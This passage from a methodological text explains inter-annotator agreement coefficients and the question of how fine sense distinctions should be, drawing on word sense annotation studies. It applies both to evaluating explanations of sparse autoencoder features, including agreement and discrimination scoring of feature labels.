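Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to any number of judges. For each excerpt, it takes the share of pairs of judges who agree. If two judges say yes and one says no, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the excerpt contributes 1/3. With c judges, of whom nₖ chose option k, the formula for one excerpt is:

agreement = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (c(c − 1))

Aₒ is the average of this value over all excerpts. To calculate expected agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools all annotators' answers and uses Aₑ = Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of all answers that were option k. The rest of the calculation follows Cohen's formula. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of answers for every excerpt, but they can come from different people.

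Pooling matters when judges accept excerpts at different rates. Suppose that, of 100 excerpts, the broad reader of the "tight end" explanation accepts 60 and the narrow reader accepts 40 of those 60. They agree on 80 excerpts. Cohen's kappa uses each reader's own rate, so expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and kappa is 0.62. Fleiss' kappa pools the rates and treats both readers as accepting half the excerpts, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. Cohen's kappa is higher because it treats some of the disagreement caused by the readers' different rates as expected by chance.

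Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled calculation when researchers want to know whether other judges would reproduce the labels. Researchers normally want to know this in feature scoring, because one model judges thousands of explanations and they can check only a sample with further judges. The two kappas usually differ only slightly, but researchers call both "kappa", and Artstein asks authors to say which one they mean.

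### Krippendorff's alpha and ordered ratings

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two answers to the same excerpt. Dₑ is the average distance between any two answers in the study, so alpha also pools the judges' answers. For yes/no answers, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. In the skewed sample, alpha is 0.236 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.232, because alpha includes a small correction for sample size. Alpha is useful in practice because it allows missing answers and lets researchers choose a distance that suits the task.

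The choice of distance matters for rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 3, a judge who gives 2 where another gives 3 has disagreed less than one who gives 0, but ordinary kappa treats the two cases alike. Weighted kappa is Cohen's remedy for two judges:

κ(weighted) = 1 − Σ w(i, j)O(i, j) / Σ w(i, j)E(i, j)

O(i, j) is the share of excerpts that the first judge graded i and the second graded j. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, calculated from each judge's own distribution of grades. The weight w(i, j) measures how serious the disagreement is. Linear weights use the gap between the grades, so a gap of 3 counts three times as much as a gap of 1. Quadratic weights use the square of the gap, so a gap of 3 counts nine times as much.

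Suppose two judges both give grade 0 to 40 excerpts and both give grade 3 to another 40. On the remaining 20, one gives 2 and the other gives 3, with each judge giving the lower grade half the time. Ordinary kappa is 0.66, linear weighted kappa is 0.86 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.95. All three values come from the same grades, so a reported kappa means little unless the paper states which weights it used.

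### When every item has its own options

Cohen's and Fleiss' formulas assume that annotators choose from the same options for every item. Word sense annotation doesn't meet this assumption, because each word, such as "horse" or "change", has its own list of senses. If researchers pool the answers for many words, each sense makes up a tiny share of them, and the agreement expected by chance falls almost to zero. This underestimates chance agreement, since two annotators who guess at random between two senses of a word will match half the time.

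Free-marginal kappa calculates chance from the length of the list. With K options, all equally likely:

κ(free) = (Aₒ − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) show in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* how much the estimate of chance agreement can affect kappa. Three professional lexicographers independently chose senses for 363 difficult uses of words, each with its own list of 2 to 49 candidates. With all the senses pooled, chance agreement was no more than 0.017 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.537. When chance agreement was calculated from each item's own number of candidates, its average rose to 0.21 and kappa fell to 0.43.

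The same would apply if judges sorted a feature's excerpts by choosing the best of several descriptions. For the "buff" feature, the options might be "separation or protection", "the character Buffy" and "neither", while another feature might have five options. Agreement on 80% of excerpts would give a free-marginal kappa of 0.70 for the first feature and 0.75 for the second. An obvious weakness of the formula is that adding options no judge would choose raises the result. With ten options, the same 80% would give 0.78.

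Free-marginal kappa also ignores how often judges chose each option. According to the documentation for statsmodels, a statistics library for Python, the multi-judge version is never lower than Fleiss' kappa. That holds when both coefficients use the same list of options, which is why the lexicographers' figure could fall once each item had its own list. The next table gives five coefficients for the two samples of 100 excerpts. The last, AC1, is the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa.

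| Coefficient | How it estimates chance for yes/no answers | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each judge's own rate of yes answers | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | The pooled rate of yes answers | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The pooled rate, corrected for sample size | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Free-marginal kappa | Yes and no equally likely | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled rate of yes answers | 0.80 | 0.89 |

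Researchers with skewed samples sometimes switch to a coefficient from the bottom of this table. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language models as judges, omits Cohen's kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports observed agreement, AC1 and PABAK (the same as free-marginal kappa for yes/no answers). *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who warn that AC1 is not a fixed version of kappa because it uses a different model of chance.

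The warning seems right for feature explanations. Of the 12 excerpts in the skewed sample that at least one judge rejected, both judges rejected only 2. A coefficient of 0.89 shows that the judges seldom differed, but not that they can tell which excerpts fall outside the explanation.

### What sense annotation found

*A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Ng, Lim and Foo, 1999) compared two groups of annotators who had separately tagged the same Brown Corpus sentences with WordNet senses, one group for SemCor and the other for the DSO corpus. The comparison covered 191 common nouns and verbs in 30,315 sentences. The two groups had chosen the same sense in about 57% of the sentences.

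Ng and colleagues then calculated kappa separately for each word, pooling the two groups' answers as Fleiss did, and found an average of 0.317. Nouns had higher observed agreement than verbs (58% against 56%) but lower average kappa (0.300 against 0.347), presumably because their labels were more concentrated on a single sense. For the noun "change", observed agreement was 38% and kappa was −0.09. WordNet has separate senses for the event of changing, the act of changing something and the result of a change, and annotators could easily defend more than one for the same sentence.

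The two groups may have differed in training as well as in judgement. *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators* (Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues, 2010) reduced that uncertainty by using one pool of six trained undergraduates. For each of ten words, five or six of them tagged 100 sentences with one WordNet sense per sentence.

| Word | Part of speech | Senses listed | Senses used | Alpha |
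|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | noun | 10 | 8 | 0.68 |
| long | adjective | 9 | 4 | 0.67 |
| work | noun | 7 | 7 | 0.62 |
| fair | adjective | 10 | 6 | 0.54 |
| quiet | adjective | 6 | 5 | 0.49 |
| land | noun | 11 | 9 | 0.49 |
| show | verb | 12 | 10 | 0.46 |
| tell | verb | 8 | 8 | 0.46 |
| know | verb | 11 | 10 | 0.37 |
| say | verb | 11 | 10 | 0.37 |

Words with more senses did not always have lower agreement. "Time" had ten senses and the highest alpha, while "quiet" had the fewest senses and a middling alpha. Alpha had a correlation of −0.38 with the number of senses listed and −0.56 with the number used. With only ten words, correlations of this size could be due to chance, though there may be a real but modest effect. Equally trained annotators can agree well on one word and poorly on another, and Passonneau and colleagues attribute this variation to the words' meanings, the contexts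 and individual differences among the annotators.

Artstein and Poesio report an even wider spread in an experiment by Jean Véronis, in which six untrained annotators tagged French words with dictionary senses. Weighted kappa averaged between 0.41 and 0.46 for each part of speech, but for individual words it ranged from 0.007 for the adjective *correct* to 0.92 for the noun *détention*.

### Agreement for each feature

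These results are a reason to report agreement for every feature separately. The average alpha for the ten words above is 0.52, which is a poor guide to agreement on "time" or "say". Likewise, an average over a thousand features could hide hundreds of explanations that judges cannot apply consistently.

Pooling the answers before calculating the coefficient is worse than averaging. Suppose the judges in the skewed sample also assess a second feature. Both say no to 88 excerpts and yes to 2, and they disagree on the other 10, with each judge saying yes to 5 of them. Kappa is 0.23 for each feature, but when the 200 excerpts are pooled, the judges share 90 yes answers and 90 no answers, and kappa rises to 0.80. The pooled figure shows that both judges recognize that one explanation fits most of its excerpts and the other doesn't, but not that they agree on which excerpts are the exceptions.

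Artstein found this effect in real data. Four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5, and their alpha was 0.786. When he separated the replies by type, alpha was 0.794 for direct answers but 0.097 for evasive ones, which made up about half the data. He compares this to two people guessing the weights of elephants and mice, who could agree almost perfectly overall even if they couldn't tell a heavy mouse from a light one.

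Judges should agree easily that random inactive excerpts don't fit an explanation, and this will raise kappa even if their agreement on borderline cases is no better than chance. Researchers who include excerpts from similar features should therefore also report agreement on those excerpts alone.

### Verbal labels for kappa

Authors often describe a coefficient in words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values below 0 are poor, up to 0.2 slight, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. Computational linguists have mostly followed a stricter convention from Krippendorff, under which values above 0.8 are good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow "tentative conclusions". Krippendorff later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.65 is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative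 conclusions under Krippendorff's convention.

None of these boundaries is based on how much disagreement a given use of the labels can tolerate. They also don't account for uncertainty in the estimate. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced sample and −0.09 to 0.56 for the skewed one. Agreement in the skewed sample is rated "fair", but it could be anywhere from poor to moderate.

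The scales fail altogether when researchers can choose how to measure distance. Artstein and Poesio had annotators mark the stretch of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. For the same annotations, alpha was as high as 0.999 when they compared the positions of the marks within the whole dialogue, and as low as 0.122 when they measured the positions from the referring word.

Artstein and Poesio favour 0.8 if a threshold is unavoidable, but doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose. James (2026) reviews similar criticism of fixed thresholds in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. For a feature explanation, the most useful addition is a table showing how many excerpts both judges accepted, both rejected, only the first accepted, and only the second accepted. Readers can calculate any of the yes/no coefficients from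 those four counts.

### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement may result from an unclear explanation. If judges disagree over how literally to take "directional movement", their answers will differ in the same way across many excerpts, and clearer wording should help. Cinková, Holub and Kríž (2012), in *Managing Uncertainty in Semantic Tagging*, used agreement to check descriptions of 30 English verbs. Three annotators each tagged 50 concordance lines per verb. Where kappa was low and the pattern of confusion suggested a fault in the description, a lexicographer revised it and the annotators tagged 50 new lines. New lines are essential because annotators might remember the old ones.

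Sometimes the excerpt is too short to show what a word means. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth," a sentence from Philippov and colleagues' material, "study" could mean the research or the document describing it. The meaning becomes clear only from the next sentence, which mentions a report. Feature excerpts of 17 or 32 tokens will often end before such a clue. A researcher can check for this by showing the judges more of the text, but the explanation then has to fit information the feature may not have had, because in a model that processes text from left to right, an activation can't depend on later words.

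Agreement can also be low because one judge is careless or is following a different rule. Recalculating the coefficient without each judge in turn will usually expose this. When Passonneau and colleagues left out one annotator for the word "long", alpha rose from 0.67 to 0.80. That annotator had treated phrases such as "in the long term" as fixed expressions with meanings of their own, rather than answering at random. Artstein warns that an outlier isn't necessarily a worse annotator than the others.

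Finally, judges may disagree because there is no single right answer. Three lexicographers read a news report of a court ruling, which said there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and the third chose the legal one, and each gave a sensible written reason. More care would not have settled the disagreement, because the sentence fits both definitions. A shorter list of senses can remove this sort of disagreement, but it also loses a distinction. Cinková and colleagues regard some confusion of this kind as inevitable in sense tagging.

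Two judges are rarely enough to distinguish these causes of disagreement. With five or six, a researcher can see whether most disagreements involve a few excerpts, one judge, or the same two interpretations.

### Why agreement does not establish truth

High agreement shows that judges apply an explanation consistently, but they may be consistently wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice. Two language models can too, and a single model can repeat its own. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested language models that choose the better of two answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same pairs again. But when they saw every pair in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%. An unbiased judge would choose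 each position 50% of the time. Two fuzzing judges who both followed Chen's centre-token rule would also agree perfectly without using the explanation.

Feature researchers can also compare the judges' shared answer with the feature's activation. Two people would hardly ever disagree about whether a sentence mentions a day of the week, yet the neuron with that explanation was inactive on a "Thursday". Judges would agree almost perfectly on that explanation, so its failed predictions would come from a wrong claim about the neuron rather than from unclear wording. If judges disagree, the accuracy of any one of them depends on how that judge reads the explanation, and a more precise wording might raise or lower that accuracy.

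## How fine should the distinctions be?

When annotators disagree because two listed senses both fit a sentence, a dictionary maker can merge them. Computational linguists have often done this with WordNet, and agreement has usually gone up. Part of the rise is automatic, because fewer labels leave fewer ways to disagree. Merging also loses information. Feature explanations involve the same trade-off. Judges can easily agree on where a broad explanation applies, but it may fit many other features just as well.

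### Why WordNet's senses gave trouble

Ide and Wilks, in *Making Sense About Sense*, repeat a common complaint that WordNet's makers designed it to record how similar words are to one another, not to separate the senses of a single word. WordNet divides verbs especially finely. Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum, in *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, give the example of "play". WordNet has separate senses for playing on an instrument ("the band played on"), playing a melody ("play it again, Sam") and playing an instrument ("play the flute"), though all three can describe the same event. A tagger who reads only that someone "played superbly" has no way to choose among them. WordNet also tends to split verbs by grammar, so "he chilled the soup" and "the soup chilled" contain different senses of "chill".

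Other dictionaries divide the same words into different senses. Hector, a dictionary that lexicographers built for research in the 1990s, lists 27 senses of "shake", while WordNet lists 15. Hector separates shaking hands, shaking a fist and shaking one's head, which WordNet does not, but it doesn't distinguish gentle trembling, rapid vibration and swaying as WordNet does. Palmer and colleagues regard both divisions as justifiable.

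### Grouping senses

Palmer and colleagues tagged 29 verbs for Senseval-2, a 2001 competition for word sense disambiguation programs. The verbs averaged about 16 WordNet senses each, and two trained annotators agreed on 71% of the sentences. The researchers then sorted each verb's senses into groups. Two people did this independently, without consulting the tagged sentences, and a third settled the differences. They grouped a specialised sense with the general one it narrows. They kept senses apart if, for example, the verb took different kinds of object, or if one sense meant creating something and the other changing something that already existed.

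The researchers rescored the existing answers, counting two senses from the same group as a match, and agreement rose from 71% to 82%. When they assigned the senses at random to the same number of groups, agreement rose only to 74%, so having fewer labels explains about 3 of the 11 points. In a later experiment, annotators tagged directly with the groups, using more explicit criteria, and agreed 86% of the time.

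In a sample of 50 sentences containing the verb "develop", an annotator's tags matched the adjudicated ones in 33 cases by individual sense and in 45 by group of senses. Three of the 12 additional matches involved phrases like "develop a better way to introduce crystallography techniques", where annotators had to decide whether a "way" is a product or a theory. In another three, WordNet's senses required them to decide whether a tumour arises spontaneously, as a religious movement does, or grows naturally, as a flower does. Palmer and colleagues remark that few doctors would claim to know.

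### The OntoNotes rule

OntoNotes, a project that annotated more than a million words of English, made agreement a condition for using a set of senses at all. Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *OntoNotes*, describe the procedure:

1. A linguist groups a word's WordNet senses and writes down the criteria for each group.
2. Two people annotate 50 sentences with the groups.
3. If they agree on at least 90%, the groups go into use. Otherwise the linguist revises them, and annotators try again on new sentences.

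WordNet lists 22 senses of "drive". The groups include travelling by vehicle, forcing something into a position or state, exerting energy on behalf of something, and making an object move fast by striking it. "Drive a nail" went into the second group with "he drives me mad", and "drive a golf ball" went into the fourth, though another linguist might have put the nail and the golf ball together.

If the second version of a word's groups also fell short, the linguist made a third, and the project used it whatever its agreement. *Number or Nuance* (Brown, Rood and Palmer, 2010) reports that by 2009 about 2,000 frequent verbs had reached at least 87% agreement.

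A target for agreement needs a second constraint, because giving "drive" a single sense would always meet the target. In OntoNotes, the linguist's criteria limited how far senses could be merged. Ng and colleagues instead used a program that merged a word's senses step by step, in whatever way removed disagreements between their two groups of annotators, until kappa reached 0.8. People who inspected some of the results found the merged senses closely related. But Brown and colleagues object that the program built the senses to fit existing answers, so annotators might agree less when they used those senses directly. A language model that rewrote feature explanations until its judges agreed would carry the same risk, and could produce explanations as empty as "words in a sentence".

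### Charging less for near misses

A researcher can keep the fine list of senses instead of merging them, and penalise close mistakes less. Resnik and Yarowsky (1997), in *A Perspective on Word Sense Disambiguation Methods and Their Evaluation*, illustrate this with "bank". If the correct sense is the financial institution, the penalty is 1 for choosing the building that houses it, 2 for a supply or reserve, and 4 for a shoreline. The usual exact-match score treats all three answers as equally wrong.

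Their formula also handles programs that spread their bets over several senses:

average cost = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(cᵢ, sⱼ) × Pr(sⱼ | contextᵢ)

N is the number of test sentences, cᵢ is the correct sense in sentence i, d is the penalty for confusing it with sense sⱼ, and Pr is the probability that the program gives to sⱼ. Suppose the correct sense is the institution, and a program gives it a probability of 0.4 and the building 0.6. The program's penalty on that sentence is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If it had given the 0.6 to the shoreline instead, the penalty would have been 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The same values of d can serve as the distances in weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

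Resnik and Yarowsky suggest basing the penalties for confusing senses on a dictionary's hierarchy, on experiments that show which senses people confuse, or on the task. For example, a program that reads text aloud only needs to separate senses of "bass" that are pronounced differently, and a translation program only needs to separate senses that the other language expresses with different words. They expanded the paper in 1999 with a study that derived distances between senses from how other languages translate them.

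The right penalties for mistakes in judging feature explanations likewise depend on the task. A judge who accepts "defensive end" under the explanation about tight ends has made a smaller mistake than one who accepts the names of months. That smaller mistake hardly matters to a researcher looking for any feature about football, but it is the most important one the judge could make if the researcher needs to tell this feature from another that responds to defensive ends. A reduced penalty would then hide it.

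### Too many senses, or senses too alike?

Low agreement on WordNet's senses could arise because annotators lose track of a long list or because they cannot tell neighbouring senses apart. If length is the problem, showing fewer senses at a time should help. Brown and colleagues tested both possibilities on 40 verbs, with about 70 sentences per verb.

Nearly every OntoNotes sense combines whole WordNet senses. "Control", for instance, has eight senses in WordNet and two in OntoNotes: exercising power or keeping something within limits, and verifying something against a standard. This grouping let Brown and colleagues shorten the list of senses without making it coarser. They took only sentences that fell under a verb's most frequent OntoNotes sense and offered annotators only the WordNet senses within it.

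| Comparison | Average number of senses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All WordNet senses / OntoNotes senses | 14.6 / 6.2 | 56% / 91% |
| All WordNet senses / WordNet senses within one group | 14.6 / 5.6 | 59% / 53% |
| WordNet senses within one group / OntoNotes senses | 5.6 / 6.2 | 53% / 91% |

Cutting the list from about 15 senses to about 6 did not improve agreement. Agreement was 6 points lower with the short list, a difference that could easily be chance. When the lists were of similar length, agreement was much higher for coarse senses than for fine ones. Brown and colleagues conclude that nuance, rather than the number of senses, limits agreement. This is consistent with the weak relation between agreement and number of senses that Passonneau and colleagues found for ten words.

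The 91% agreement makes coarse senses look somewhat better than they are, because OntoNotes had revised its groups until annotators agreed about 90% of the time. The third comparison is also uneven, because every sentence in the short-list condition required a choice among closely related senses, while the OntoNotes sentences included easy choices between distant ones. Neither problem affects the second comparison, which shows that the length of the list did not cause the disagreement.

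For features, this suggests that giving a judge three descriptions instead of ten will help little if the three are nearly the same. The descriptions have to differ in ways that a reader can detect in the excerpts.

### The same answers at two levels

Philippov and colleagues tested whether their three lexicographers would agree if the senses were coarser. They deliberately chose 363 hard uses, sending a use to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 contradicted its label in an existing test set. Agreement on ordinary text would therefore be higher.

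The researchers then regraded the lexicographers' answers on a coarser scale. Glite, the company behind the study, makes a dictionary for language learners and had already mapped WordNet senses to broader concepts. The published part of the map assigns 10,412 senses to 6,505 concepts. Two answers with different senses now counted as a match if both senses belonged to the same concept.

| Measure | WordNet senses | Glite concepts |
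|---|---|---|
| All three lexicographers agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Agreement between two lexicographers | 47–59% | 69–79% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |
| Kappa with chance set by each item's own options | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The lexicographers were unanimous on 129 uses at the fine level and 229 at the coarse level. Mapping the fine distinctions to coarse ones resolved 100 of the 234 disagreements and left 134.

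Many of the resolved cases depended on information that was missing from the text. For "says" in "says Ray White at Howard Hughes Medical Institute", WordNet has separate senses for uttering something aloud, expressing it in words and declaring an opinion. One lexicographer pointed out that the quotation might come from something written. In another sentence, research on a rare tumour had made possible "some fundamental insights" into cancer. One lexicographer chose the sense "far-reaching" for "fundamental", another chose "involving basic principles", and the third selected both because the context didn't show which was meant. All these senses of "say" belong to one Glite concept, and so do both senses of "fundamental". Judges would have the same difficulty with an explanation that limited a feature to *spoken* statements, so "reported statements" would be better unless the activations themselves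 distinguished speech from writing.

Chance explains some of the improvement. The average use had 7.7 candidate senses but only 4.2 candidate concepts, so the agreement expected from guessing rose from 0.21 to 0.37. Correcting for this, as in the last row of the table, reduces the gain only from 0.20 to 0.17.

Since the map was the company's own, Philippov and colleagues repeated the exercise with three public ones. They also checked how closely each map matched the way five professional dictionaries divide 100 words into senses.

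| Sense list | Groups per word | Fleiss' kappa | Match with dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet senses | 5.50 | 0.537 | – |
| Coarse Sense Inventory | 4.40 | 0.645 | 72.9% |
| Glite | 3.34 | 0.740 | 76.5% |
| WordNet supersenses | 2.86 | 0.683 | 58.1% |
| WordNet Domains | 2.74 | 0.575 | 58.5% |

Every map raised kappa, but the coarsest, WordNet Domains, raised it least. It groups senses by subject area, which apparently didn't match the lexicographers' disagreements. The comparison is rough, because the public maps use categories that many words share, and this increases kappa's deduction for chance agreement. Still, agreement clearly depends on more than the number of groups.

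### Comparing a merger with random mergers

Merging labels can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so raw agreement cannot fall, even if the merger makes no sense. To find out how much of their gain would have come from arbitrary merging, Philippov and colleagues drew 1,000 random maps. Each kept the number and sizes of Glite's groups for every word but shuffled which senses went into them. For example, if Glite had divided a word's four senses into one pair and two singles, a random map did too, but the pair could be any of the six possible ones.

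The thousand random maps raised kappa by 0.093 on average, and 97.5% of them raised it by 0.127 or less. Glite's map raised it by 0.203, more than any random map did. So arbitrary merging could account for a little under half of the gain, and the rest came from merging senses that the lexicographers confused. Palmer and colleagues' random groups produced a smaller share of the gain, perhaps because their verbs had more senses, which makes a random group less likely to contain the two that annotators mixed up.

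Any claim that broader feature labels are more reliable needs this control. Suppose two judges sort 100 excerpts for the feature about returning and retreating under four descriptions: physical return, retreat, return of a right or duty, and other changes of direction. They agree on 60.

| Descriptions the judges confused | Excerpts | Agreement if merged |
|---|---|---|
| Physical return and retreat | 20 | 80% |
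| Physical return and return of a right or duty | 8 | 68% |
| Retreat and return of a right or duty | 6 | 66% |
| Physical return and other changes | 2 | 62% |
| Retreat and other changes | 2 | 62% |
| Return of a right or duty and other changes | 2 | 62% |

Merging two descriptions at random raises agreement by an average of 40/6, or about 6.7 points. Merging physical return with retreat raises it by 20 points, which suggests that the judges could not reliably tell them apart. Merging retreat with the return of a right or duty raises it by 6 points, which is no better than a random merger. A researcher could still make this look like an improvement by reporting only the rise from 60% to 66%.

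The researcher has to choose the groups before looking at the disagreements. Anyone who merges the pair that the judges confused most in this table will beat the random average, even if the judges were guessing. Glite's map meets this requirement because it existed before the study. A researcher who gets the idea for a merger from the judges' answers should test it on new excerpts.

Regrading works only when judges choose among several descriptions. If judges answer yes or no to a single explanation and the researcher then broadens it, they have to answer again. A fair test would compare the broader explanation with other wordings that fit about as many excerpts, since judges will rarely disagree about an explanation that fits nearly all of them.

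### What a broad label leaves out

None of these measures would penalize giving every feature the label "text". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures the information such labels lose. It uses features that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project, taken from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels average just under three words.

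The 722 labelled features carry only 235 distinct labels, and 593 of the features share theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covers 101 features. (McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, come to 746, and the paper does not explain the difference. The statistics for the 722 features are consistent with one another.)

McCann summarises the loss as descriptive resolution, the amount of information a label gives about which feature it belongs to:

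I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that carry label a. The first term is the information needed to pick out one feature from N. The second is how much of that information a reader still needs, on average, after seeing the label.

Picking out one of 16 features requires log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or four yes/no questions. With 16 different labels, every nₐ is 1, so the second term is 0 and the labels supply all 4 bits. With four labels on four features each, the second term is 4 × (4/16) × log₂ 4 = 2, so the labels supply 2 bits and leave the reader with four candidates. If one of the four labels covers 13 features and the others cover one each, the labels supply only about 1 bit.

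The maximum for McCann's 722 features is 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader about as uncertain as if they were choosing among seven equally likely features. By the formula, the label "plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 of those bits.

Resolution does not measure whether a label is true. Serial numbers used as labels would supply all 9.50 bits without describing the features. Resolution is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, just as agreement is useful only alongside a measure of what the labels distinguish.

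### Telling a feature from its neighbours

Detection scores can fail to show that features share a label. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of one feature well, it may do the same for the other 100 features with that label. McCann proves that two features with the same explanation and exactly the same active excerpts must get the same score, but concedes that the proof is trivial. The proof also covers only features that no description of their active excerpts could separate. The interesting cases are features whose activity overlaps but is not identical.

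For these McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which works as follows:

1. Find the k features whose activity overlaps most with that of the target feature. The measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw pairs of texts. In each pair, only the target is active on one text and only the neighbour on the other.
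3. Give a judge the target's explanation, and ask how probable it is that the target is active on each text.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the judge gives the target's own text the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose the target responds to plural nouns in biology and its neighbour to plural nouns in algebra. The texts might be "the enzymes bind to the membrane" and "the roots are both real". A judge given only the explanation "plural nouns" has no reason to prefer either text, and should score about 0.5. A judge given "plural nouns in biology" should nearly always be right.

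Some detection tests include excerpts from similar features, but discrimination scoring uses only such cases. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it requires 64 probabilities per feature, although a program can reuse some of them. McCann's formula counts a pair as a success only if the first probability is strictly higher, so a judge who gave both texts the same probability would score 0 instead of the intended 0.5. Counting ties as half a success would correct this. McCann has not yet run the method, so nobody knows how existing explanations would score.

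Good dictionaries have to pass a similar test. "Careful about spending money" is true of both "thrifty" and "stingy", but a learner who relied on it could accidentally insult someone. The definitions have to show that "thrifty" expresses approval and "stingy" expresses disapproval. A lexicographer could check this by giving readers one of the definitions and two sentences, each with one of the adjectives removed, and asking which sentence the definition fits better.

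But a dictionary doesn't always need to give each word its own definition. WordNet deliberately gives all the words in a synonym set one definition. A shared definition is a fault only if the words differ in a way that a reader needs to know about. The same is true of features that share a label, so the count of shared labels doesn't by itself show how many labels are faulty.

### How far the collision figures reach

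Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels in McCann's corpus mention singular or plural, and they cover 307 of the 722 features. Features that researchers collected around one grammatical topic will share labels much more often than features from a whole dictionary. McCann acknowledges that the labels for Gemma supply 62% of the possible information, compared with 81% for Pythia, largely because more of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual area. Because the corpus is not a random sample of features, its overall figure of 70% can't be used as an estimate for SAE features in general.

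McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more, but has not measured this. Exact repetition may be rarer among them, because the explanations in Paulo and colleagues' study are often full sentences, and two sentences can describe the same thing in different words. The count would treat such sentences as distinct, as it does "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) in McCann's corpus.

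Of the 106 labels shared by more than one feature, 60 span at least two layers. The features called "plural nouns" come from 18 places in two models. McCann argues that features in different layers are necessarily distinct. Their locations do differ, but they may still respond to the same words. Anyone who looks up a feature already knows its model and layer, so the explanation need not supply them. Labels that repeat within one place are better evidence of lost information. Ten features called "she" lie in a single place, as do nine called "he" and nine called "promotes plural verb forms".

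The annotators' notes are even better evidence. The annotators added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". Some features called "plural nouns" have notes about algebra or scientific contexts, and one note contains the phrase "any syntactic position". The annotators had noticed differences that the short labels left out. Keeping the notes with the labels would recover some of that information without extra work.

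McCann's other remedy, which takes less work, is to divide a feature's detection score by the number of features with an identical label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009. But changing one feature's label to "nouns in the plural" would restore its full 0.95 without adding any information. The rule would also rank some poor labels above good ones. For example, an accurate label shared by two features would drop from 0.95 to 0.475, below a unique label that scored 0.60. Discrimination scoring is much less vulnerable to rewording, because a paraphrase doesn't help a judge choose between two texts.

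It can, however, require distinctions that no reader would want. For instance, Bricken and colleagues' explanation "Arabic script" would do badly against the neighbouring feature that is active instead on some instances of "al-". To do well, the explanation would have to list the exceptions, and judges would find a longer list harder to apply consistently.

### Choosing a level

Palmer and colleagues distinguish the senses people can tell apart from the senses they need to tell apart. Agreement is relevant to the first question and discrimination to the second. Which distinctions people need depends on the purpose. When native speakers translated example sentences for "develop", Portuguese needed only one verb for nearly all of them, while Chinese and Korean needed almost as many translations as WordNet has senses for the word. Ide and Wilks note that Oxford University Press publishes its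 main English dictionary in at least four sizes, with fewer senses in the smaller ones, and they conclude that no number of senses is right for every purpose. They also find that researchers have not agreed on how far to merge senses.

Someone browsing for features related to grammar can work with "plural nouns", since opening a few extra features costs little. Someone who plans to switch off one feature and observe the effect needs to know how it differs from its neighbours, and so does anyone who claims that a model uses a particular feature for a particular task. A researcher can compare candidate labels for such purposes by reporting both measures, as in this invented example:

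| Explanation | Kappa between judges | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "plural nouns in scientific writing" | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "plural nouns for objects of serious inquiry" | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The first explanation would do for browsing and the second for an experiment on the feature. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so there is no reason to use it. Either column alone would be misleading. The first explanation has the highest kappa but barely separates the feature from its neighbours, and the third has a discrimination score that looks respectable even though judges can't agree on what the explanation covers.

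Researchers can use more than one level of distinction. Hovy and colleagues describe arranging a word's senses as a tree, with broad distinctions at the root and WordNet's senses at the leaves. Palmer and colleagues recommend letting annotators choose a whole group of senses when the text doesn't justify anything narrower. A feature explanation could likewise have a broad label and a narrower qualification, and researchers could report agreement for each. Judges who couldn't tell whether an excerpt counts as scientific writing could still record that it contains a plural noun. If no qualification helps judges separate two features, the features may respond to the same thing, in which case they should share a label.

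## Who should judge, and what should be done when judges disagree?

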